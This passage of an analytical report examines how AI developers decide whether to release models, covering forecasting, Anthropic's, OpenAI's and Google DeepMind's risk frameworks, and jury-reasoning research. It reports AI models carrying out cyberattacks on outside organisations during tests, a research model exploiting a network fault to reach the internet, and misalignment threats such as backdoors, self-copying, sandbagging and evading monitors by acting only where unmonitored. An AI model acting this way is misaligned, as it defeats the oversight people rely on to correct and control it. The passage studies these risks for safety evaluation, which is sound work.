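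The professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually. The choice of bots for the team also mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals. Some of the difference between the bot teams may be luck in which bots made the top ten, but it suggests that an evaluator who wants machine estimates should choose forecasters by their record rather than just add more of them.

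Other comparisons also indicate that AI systems have caught up with top human forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this for the institute's own set of questions. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

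There are good reasons to doubt that AI systems' forecasting skill extends to catastrophes. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that the machines' main advantage is speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. Questions about car deliveries or elections have plenty of relevant history, but a question about the first AI-enabled pandemic lacks the most important kind, a record of earlier AI-enabled pandemics.

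Even the best forecasters get worse the further ahead they look, and most tournament questions resolve within months. Hindustan Times cites research in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Developers can also improve a bot by repeatedly running it on past questions and seeing where it went wrong, which they can't do with disasters that haven't happened.

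The hardest problem is that scoring makes it almost impossible to tell which forecasts of very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 possible disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, the record favours the second forecaster by a factor of only (0.999/0.99)^50, or about 1.6. Yet with a loss ratio of 500, the release threshold is 0.2%, so the first forecast would rule out release and the second would allow it.

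Forecasters can still help with the parts of a risk estimate that can be checked soon. They could predict how long a safeguard will survive public testing, or how soon a company's monitors will notice a staged attack. Evaluators can score those predictions and use them in a risk model, as in AISI's example of attackers who give up after a certain number of hours. The estimate would then depend less on anyone's general intuitions about catastrophes, though it would still miss any route to disaster that nobody had thought to include.

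### Letting a model make the decision

Letting a language model apply the threshold would be a mistake on present evidence. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) put GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in charge of simulated deployments in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. Each model could inspect a safety report first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. In most versions, inspecting the report deducted between 0 and 60 points.

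If every hidden problem would cause a failure, inspecting gains, on average, 150 points times the probability of a problem, minus the points deducted for the report. With a deduction of 30 points, inspecting is worthwhile once that probability exceeds 20%. Across the four deductions that Tafveez used, a decision-maker who maximised points would inspect half the time when the probability was 10% and every time when it was 70%. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased the actual models' inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points.

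The stated severity of the problem had a much stronger effect, raising o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%. This is reasonable in itself, since people would want a model to give serious harm more weight than it had in the points. But it is worrying that the models' explanations didn't match their behaviour. At least 92% of the stated reasons for inspecting were about expected value, in which probability should count as much as severity. A company that uses a model to estimate the chance of harm should therefore compare the estimate with its threshold in a separate step, using a rule written beforehand.

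## How AI developers reach release decisions now

Anthropic reports every three to six months on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and available only to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic rates the dangers from misaligned models, from AI that speeds up research faster than society can cope with, and from chemical and biological weapons. It uses words such as "low" instead of comparing a probability with a limit.

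### From separate claims to one rating

The misalignment section is about models that do a lot of work inside powerful organisations. Such a model might corrupt safety research, plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic lists eight such pathways and argues that their total risk is small.

The argument divides misalignment into what Anthropic already knows about and what it doesn't. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means it would appear across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, which means it would appear only in a few. In each case the risk is a product:

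risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that this is an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but it only helps someone who can measure the factors, and Anthropic mostly describes them in words.

| Anthropic's claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities (they can get around oversight without leaving signs of it) | Unlikely |
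| Severe misalignment exists that is unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Expected harm from unknown, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | Low |

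Multiplying the factors gives the right answer only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. thezvi rejects the "somewhat likely" in the table for this reason. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, the tests and monitors have already missed it, so they are less likely to stop the harm. If safeguards would miss 90% of the harm in that situation instead of 40%, the risk is more than twice as high.

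The grade "very unlikely" for pervasive misalignment rests on four narrower claims. Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely, and so do Anthropic's alignment tests. Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models badly suggest that it is somewhat unlikely, as does a review of how Anthropic trained its current models.

Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and an evaluator would have said 50% before seeing any of this evidence. If the four bodies of evidence are independent, the evaluator can multiply the odds they imply (0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25) to get odds of 0.018, or a probability of about 1.8%. If all four reflect the same few observations, the probability stays near 20%.

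The four bodies of evidence share at least one assumption, that models lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is false, and that the evidence would then be uninformative. The probability of pervasive misalignment becomes 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 11%. That is about six times the 1.8% for independent evidence, but an evaluator might call either one "very unlikely".

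The evidence for that shared assumption is open to dispute. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current capability tests and auditing games do not strongly support developers' claims that their alignment tests are reliable. In an auditing game, investigators look for a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model. Redwood also wants developers to justify their prior beliefs about covert capabilities more carefully. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic itself says models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. They may also understand Anthropic's monitoring better than it thinks, which would make gaps in that monitoring easier to exploit.

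Those gaps matter for the claim that safeguards would probably work. According to thezvi, Anthropic reasons that a model would have to plan and try so often that monitors would catch it at least once. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being caught, a model that tries 30 times has a 96% chance of being caught at least once. But if the model tries only where there is no monitoring, more attempts don't raise its chance of being caught. Anthropic admits that its monitoring misses some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict. A second stage of filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. People then read about 50 of the remaining records a week.

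### What "unlikely" means

Anthropic carefully defines several terms in the report, including "misalignment", "pervasive" and "severe". But thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" risk from "low" or "medium", and so calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

People read words about likelihood very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

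Some organisations have since assigned numerical ranges to the words they use for likelihood. The table shows the scales used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies.

| Word | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. Defining these terms doesn't fully prevent confusion. In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. The volunteers' estimates differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they could look those meanings up. The psychologists recommended printing the numbers next to the words.

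Even with numbers attached, these scales would be too coarse for a release decision. With a loss ratio of 100, an evaluator should release a model that has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe and hold back one with a 5% chance. Both chances are "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. A scale for AI catastrophes would need most of its steps below 1%.

Anthropic's overall ratings are even harder to translate because they cover both probability and harm. A "low" risk could be a small chance of an enormous disaster or a larger chance of a lesser one. A rating can also stay the same while the risk grows. In an earlier report, Anthropic rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison with previous models is useful because the grade alone would not show the increase. But several such increases could add up to a large one even if none was big enough to change the grade.

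### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Three of its models had carried out cyberattacks on outside organisations during internal tests. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered the attacks only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

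Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. It chose the higher one out of caution, because it had become less certain.

A risk estimate should include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it has a serious flaw. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about 0.15%. If the incidents raise that chance to 5%, the overall risk rises to about 0.35%, even though nobody has found a faulty step in the argument. An incident in which models attacked real organisations and nobody noticed is a good reason to think a flaw is more likely, especially because the argument relies heavily on people noticing such behaviour.

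The incidents did not clearly fit into the structure of claims, because the report does not treat cyberattacks as a separate danger. Anthropic's staff therefore overrode their own argument using a fact outside it, much as Meehl would have set aside a formula's prediction about someone on learning that the person had broken a leg. They did so in the cautious direction, where a mistake does less harm. However, outsiders can't predict what would change the rating again, in either direction.

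thezvi doubts that "very low" was ever defensible. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If the words have consistent meanings, that claim alone rules out an overall rating of "very low". thezvi would have been inclined to choose "medium". Anthropic may have meant something looser by "low" in that claim, which readers have no way to check.

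Thezvi also objects that the eight pathways aren't a fair sample of what could go wrong, because Anthropic designed its defences with them in mind. An unexpected ninth pathway would meet weaker defences, so showing that a model can't easily follow any of the eight isn't reassuring. The incidents at OpenAI in the summer support this worry, since thezvi regards most of the damage there as a side effect of models pursuing other goals, while Anthropic's pathways mostly describe deliberate sabotage.

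ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company found a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, that had lasted eleven months. Anthropic therefore decided that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, which it had rated "very low" in February, had been "low". After a few more reports, outsiders could use corrections like this one to count how often Anthropic's ratings had been too optimistic and adjust the latest ones accordingly.

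METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses AI risk, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the text of the internal report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers can reasonably do both, because they can use their own knowledge of the models to agree with a conclusion that its author has not properly supported.

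METR had done the same in the spring with a different part of Anthropic's February report, on whether AI could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, and METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

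If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would have missed most of this. In this report's terms, METR assigned the survey a likelihood ratio close to 1 and reached a low posterior probability from other evidence. A developer that took the agreement as an endorsement of its method might use the same survey again for a model for which it had no other evidence.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

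Anthropic's policy also sets a capability threshold for AI research, which is reached when automation doubles the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic describes this threshold as a potential early warning. It most fears a runaway process in which AI keeps improving AI, with an effect like scaling up Anthropic's models by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year.

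A doubling sounds easy to measure, but a company can't rerun its own year without AI. Anthropic therefore looks at several indirect signs. One is CoBench, an internal test built from research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem, and the test leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. thezvi gives the scores:

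| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's mark for a model that could fully replace its research staff | 85% |

Model 2 is well short of 85%, but that is weak evidence about whether it has reached the threshold. The 85% mark is for replacing researchers, and the pace of research could double long before AI can do that. If AI did half of the work almost instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. METR had made this point about the February report, which it thought overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

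The scores are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview, but a gap of 4.5 points on a 200-problem test could easily be chance. On a broader index of many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. Its lead on CoBench looks much larger. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and neglected its other skills. If so, CoBench is a better guide to this danger than the broader index.

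In August Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold, but said it was "less confident" than before. According to ai.rud.is, one reason was that models now score too high on Anthropic's best tests of individual tasks for those tests to measure improvement. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

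A developer can report either case as "not crossed", even if it had much better evidence for the same verdict a year earlier. A probability would have shown the difference. If the chance that a model had crossed the threshold rose from 2% to 35%, the verdict would stay the same, but the developer would have much more reason to prepare.

### How the threshold could be crossed while the risk stayed low

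METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main figures from a companion report. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Scores on the combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR estimated that the pace in October 2026 was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

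The threshold counts only acceleration that comes from automation. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 for the ends of the confidence interval. The best estimate is therefore below 2, but the true value could well be higher than 2.

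The choice of baseline could also determine whether the threshold was crossed. The threshold refers to the pace before AI sped up research, while METR compared recent progress with a period, ending in October 2025, in which Anthropic's staff were already using AI. If AI had raised the pace by 10% in that period, a measured speedup of 1.9 would be about 2.1 relative to the pace before AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. However, METR's figures describe October and Anthropic's claim was about July, so the figures can't show exactly what the pace was in July.

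Other evidence pointed in the same direction but was hard to weigh. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company as a whole was clearly not progressing 12 times as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and work that AI speeds up may have to wait for work that it doesn't. According to METR's statement on its methods, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

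METR's two conclusions are compatible because one is about whether the July models had crossed the threshold and the other is about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the models had crossed it, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe if they had, and a 0.05% chance if they hadn't. The overall chance of catastrophe would be 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 0.05%, or 0.23%. Someone could call that low and still find it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant to give early warning, so the risk should still be low when a model reaches it.

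By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have ambitious new security against the best-resourced attackers, and logs of all critical AI development that AI can search for signs of trouble. It also plans to have systematic alignment assessments, and internal testers who find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programme combined.

These plans make it important to decide what to do when nobody is sure whether a model has crossed the threshold. The formula for release decisions also applies here, with "prepare" in place of "hold back". If being caught unprepared is four times as bad as preparing too early, Anthropic should treat the threshold as crossed once the probability reaches 20%. METR's "plausible" would then be enough to act on. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not would treat the two mistakes as equally bad, which makes little sense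 for an early warning.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to its policy.

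The threshold was easier to check than the overall rating. METR could test the claim that progress had not doubled and say how far its estimate was from the threshold, but it had no similar threshold to use when it assessed whether risk was "low". The disadvantage is that a developer can change the threshold. The August report revised the thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. thezvi found the new wording on research harder to follow but acceptable. The new wording on weapons is narrower, since it considers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise.

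Revising a threshold can improve it, and a company that could never relax a rule would be reluctant to adopt strict ones. But thezvi expects developers to rewrite a threshold, or find another way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A revision is therefore much more suspicious when a model is about to cross the threshold than when none is near it. A developer could address most of this suspicion by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording.

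### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

This way of working dates from version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic was committed to slowing down or stopping, regardless of what its rivals did, if it could not provide enough assurance that its models were safe. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, describes its main subject as a shift of emphasis from thresholds that rule a danger in or out to assessments of overall risk.

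Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work, though it can change the roadmap. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, large advances in capability face veto points involving the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

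Critics objected to the new policy and to how it replaced the old one. thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new document is a plan rather than a set of commitments. Because Anthropic can change it at any time, outsiders have to trust the company. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance would largely have failed if the company did not meet the standards it recommends for everyone, at least while it was in the lead. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the change among decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was.

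Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin that the change was necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. As evidence of good faith, he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. For example, it had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

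The argument has some force, because one company's restraint prevents less harm if a rival would soon release a similar model anyway. If the loss ratio is 100 but 80% of the harm would happen whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic's own decision has a loss ratio of only 20, and the release threshold rises from about 1% to 4.8%. But every leading developer can make the same calculation. Five companies could each release a model with a 4% chance of being unsafe, each correctly believing that it had added little to the danger, even though all of them would have preferred everyone to keep to 1%. This is a good reason for rules that bind all developers, but a weaker reason for a company to drop its own commitment before such rules exist, because the commitment might have helped persuade the others.

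Anthropic's risk reports give both the absolute risk from its models and the additional risk given that other developers exist, so readers can at least see which of the two a decision depends on.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

The other developers also combine a few numbers with a great deal of judgement, but they use them at different points.

| Developer | Where numbers come in | What people judge | Who decides |
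|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test scores and the doubling threshold for research | The grade for each claim and for overall risk | Executives, with veto points for the board and the trust |
| OpenAI | Results of tests on models and safeguards | Whether the protections are sufficient at each stage | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Test scores that trigger an alert | Whether a model has reached a critical level, and whether the safety case is adequate | The company's internal governance bodies |

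OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sealed-off environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company makes it available to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

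The most important protections change from stage to stage. During training, OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, so it relies on containment and monitoring. Later, when the model has more access, OpenAI depends more on the model's behavior and on controls in the surrounding system.

Staged reviews make sense because the harm an unsafe model can do grows with its access. Suppose that, compared with a needless delay, an unsafe model would do 5 times as much harm in a sealed environment, 50 times as much inside the company and 500 times as much in public. Access would then be justified only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below about 17%, 2% and 0.2%, respectively. A model with a 1% chance of being unsafe could go to employees but not to the public, and its work for employees would provide evidence for the last review. OpenAI similarly asks whether the combined protections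 are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and again sets no numerical threshold.

These loss ratios are low only if containment works. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that on 20 September a research model in training used a fault in the network's address system to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of escaping from its sealed environment and doing as much harm as one in public use, the loss ratio for that stage in the example rises from 5 to about 55, and the threshold falls from 17% to 1.8%.

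Anthropic has a comparable step. Before letting its staff use Model 2 widely, it held a formal review and tried the model in a few places with better controls. thezvi welcomes this but notes that the review was much shorter than one for a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people and relied on tests of earlier versions of the model. If a company never releases a model, the decision to let staff use it widely may be the most important one anyone makes about it.

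Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI chooses which dangers to track by asking whether each is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring a danger to be measurable is understandable in a policy built on capability thresholds, but it can exclude dangers for which the evidence is worst. In 2025 OpenAI put deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category, for which it still had to develop good evaluations. Either could make measurements of the other dangers misleading.

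OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it was rewriting that framework in the summer of 2026, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Many projects had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. Like Anthropic, OpenAI found that it had to revise its thresholds just as its models reached them.

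The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework define "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. Because the company tests models only at intervals, it also sets lower alert thresholds. A model that reaches one might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, released it and began preparing a response.

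An alert threshold is a sensible way to handle uncertain measurements. If tests can understate a model's score by 15 points and the next model might gain 10, an alert set 25 points below the critical level should go off in time. The threshold is much easier to apply than a judgement about risk, since anyone with the score can see whether the model has reached it. But it only determines when people must look more closely. They still have to decide whether the model has reached the critical level and whether the safety case for releasing it is good enough, and the framework sets no probability for either decision.

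In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a condition that calls for a documented "margin of safety". The right size for this margin, like the one the EU's code requires, depends on how far off the estimate could be. A model that scores 20 points below a limit has a comfortable margin if the test is accurate to within 5 points, but hardly any if better tools could raise its score by 20.

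## How evaluators reason compared with jurors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave the last step of a release decision to human judgement. Psychologists have learned most about this kind of judgement from mock trials, in which volunteers hear a case and give a verdict.

### Jurors build stories

Evidence at a trial arrives in an awkward order. Each witness knows only a few pieces, and often nobody saw the most important moment. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) proposes that jurors cope by building a story in which people's motives explain what they did. They fill the gaps from general knowledge, then choose the verdict that best fits the story. In this "story model", the evidence affects the verdict only through the story.

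Hastie and Pennington (1996) argue in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* that a story is more convincing when it accounts for most of the evidence, contains no contradictions, matches how things usually happen and has no missing parts. Confidence in it falls if a second story does equally well. What seems plausible depends on experience, which may be why Black and white Americans reacted so differently when a jury acquitted Simpson of murder. The defence claimed that police had planted blood, and people who knew of other cases of police racism found that easier to believe.

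People might also decide first and make up a story afterwards. To test this, Pennington and Hastie played 130 students a recording of 100 statements, 50 for each side, based on a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Each side's statements came either in the order the events had happened or in the order witnesses had described them. The table shows how many students chose a guilty verdict.

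| | Defence in witness order | Defence in story order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 78% | 59% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 63% | 31% |

The students heard the same case, but the share voting guilty ranged from 31% to 78%. People were also most confident when the evidence came in story order, according to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011). In a related experiment, people who had voted guilty were more likely than others to falsely remember reading statements that fitted the prosecution's story.

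A safety case is a well-organised argument for release, while the objections to it may be scattered through comments and test logs. If evaluators react as the students did, the developer gains an advantage unrelated to the model's safety. This is an inference from mock trials, but it takes little effort to address the problem by arranging the objections into one connected account of how the model could be unsafe.

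### A verdict changes how the evidence looks

The legal scholar Dan Simon studies coherence-based reasoning, in which the conclusion people are forming from the evidence also changes how strong each piece of evidence seems to them.

In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (2001), Simon, Pham and colleagues gave 50 students an invented libel case. A software company had collapsed after an investor posted a negative message about it online. The two sides disagreed about six points, such as whether the message caused the collapse and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't. The students rated similar questions before hearing of the case. They rated the arguments in the case after reading it, when they had been told not to decide yet, and again after giving a verdict.

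The case was closely balanced, with verdicts split 49% to 51%, yet 93% of the students were at least moderately confident in their verdict. Their ratings had already shifted towards one side or the other before they committed to a verdict. In further experiments, the same shift appeared in students who were only trying to memorise or understand the case.

In an earlier experiment with the same materials, Keith Holyoak and Simon changed the information about one argument, and the students' views shifted on all the others, including unrelated ones. The students also had trouble recalling their earlier views.

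Distortions like these could greatly change a calculated probability. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% chance that a model is unsafe and has four independent results, two with a likelihood ratio of 2 and two with a ratio of 0.5. Together they leave the probability at 10%. An evaluator leaning towards release might read the ratios as 1.5 and 0.4 and get 3.8%, while one leaning against it might read them as 2.5 and 0.67 and get 24%. Neither has misread any single result badly. Formulas therefore protect against this bias only if people set the inputs before they form an overall view, as in the mediating assessments protocol.

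*Thin empirics* (Simon, 2019) applies this research to relative plausibility, the theory that courts compare whole explanations. Simon tends to agree that this theory describes legal proof best, but considers the story model too narrow to support a general theory. The libel case suggests one reason, since students' views on whether the internet resembles a newspaper shifted along with their other views, even though that resemblance isn't an event in anyone's story.

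Simon finds better scientific support for the broader idea that people judge evidence as a whole, but warns that doing so distorts the evidence. A juror may dismiss a fact that should have raised a doubt, or turn a hesitant opinion into a firm one. Information from outside the trial can also affect how jurors interpret the evidence that the judge allowed. Hastie (2019), in *The case for relative plausibility theory*, accepts the theory as a mostly valid description of jurors but finds it less satisfying as a guide to what they should do. The same distinction applies to release decisions, where people's natural tendency to judge evidence as a whole does not justify letting evaluators do so.

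*How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes a range of jurors, from those who build one story and ignore whatever doesn't fit to those who build several and test each against the evidence. The jurors who built only one story chose more extreme verdicts and felt very certain. So a company shouldn't give extra weight to the reviewer who seems surest, at least until it knows how many explanations that reviewer considered.

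### Judging step by step or all at once

*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) compared two ways of asking for a judgement. Its 159 participants judged a case loosely based on Sally Clark's. Some updated their probability of guilt after each piece of evidence, while others gave a figure only after each side's full set. Everyone also estimated how likely the evidence was if the defendant was guilty and if she was innocent, so the researchers could calculate the probability of guilt that each person's own numbers implied.

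People who judged the evidence step by step gave probabilities of guilt close to those implied by their own estimates, but whichever side spoke last had an advantage. Their average was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Among people who judged each set of evidence as a whole, the order made no significant difference. However, when the defence came last, their average was 50%, while their own estimates implied 63%.

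Likelihood ratios give the same product in any order, so the step-by-step group must have rated some evidence differently depending on when they saw it, or made small errors that added up. This suggests that evaluators should give different reviewers the results in different orders and have a computer do the multiplication. Order didn't affect the people who judged the case as a whole, but they departed further from their own assessments, so the result doesn't show that whole-case judgement is safer.

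### Numbers in the standard and numbers in the evidence

In 1985 Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether mock jurors understand the standard of proof. *The dynamics of reasonable doubt* (Scurich, 2012) describes how they kept the case the same and changed only the standard and how they expressed it. When they defined the standards in words, people decided against the defendant about equally often under the weakest standard and the strictest. When they used probabilities, people decided against the defendant less often under stricter standards. Kagehiro's 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports that numbers also worked when they accompanied the legal wording, so a developer could give evaluators both a number and an explanation.

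However, a later paper, *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (2013), reports that American verbal instructions did change conviction rates in the intended direction. It also reports that even massive changes in the probability stated in the evidence, with the other facts held constant, affected neither convictions nor people's estimates of how likely a conviction was.

Jurors do sometimes use statistics, though. Kaasa, Peterson and colleagues (2007) gave 295 students a murder case with a supposed match between bullets. As a group, the students gave the match considerable weight when the statistics showed that it was informative and little or none when they showed that it wasn't. Perhaps people use a number when they can see how it should affect their conclusion. An evaluator who reports a likelihood ratio of 0.2 should therefore also say how much it changes the probability that the model is unsafe.

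Describing evidence in words can even reverse its effect. In an experiment described in NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 made mock jurors think the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, as it should. When the expert called the same evidence "weak or limited", they thought guilt less likely than before they had heard it. A ratio of 4.5 would raise a model's chance of being unsafe from 10% to 33%, but a board that heard only "weak evidence of danger" might feel reassured. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case ran a similar risk when they graded some claims as having "weak confirmation".

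Setting a numerical standard doesn't ensure that people will apply it. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, gave 67 law students a civil case in which statistics made the defendant 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely to be responsible. Telling students that the standard meant 51% didn't correct their mistakes. Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, found that people didn't apply the civil standard even when both the standard and the evidence were precise. Some of these "mistakes" may come from reluctance to rely on bare statistics, as in the blue bus case, rather than from confusion.

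The most worrying result for release decisions is that the standard of proof can shift with the evidence. In three studies, Scurich tracked mock jurors' estimates of guilt and the threshold for conviction implied by their answers. Evidence that changed the estimate also moved the threshold in the opposite direction. Close cases came to look clear, and the more the threshold shifted, the more confident jurors felt.

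This violates decision theory, because the harm of a wrong verdict doesn't depend on how likely the defendant is to be guilty. If evaluators do the same, good test results will both lower their estimate of the danger and raise the danger they are willing to accept, even if nobody relaxes the standard on purpose. This is another reason to fix the release threshold before testing starts, even if the company means to use it only as a guide.

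### How the two tasks differ

These findings come from people acting as jurors. An evaluator's job differs in ways that affect whether a number or an overall judgement makes more sense.

| | Jurors | Evaluators | Favours |
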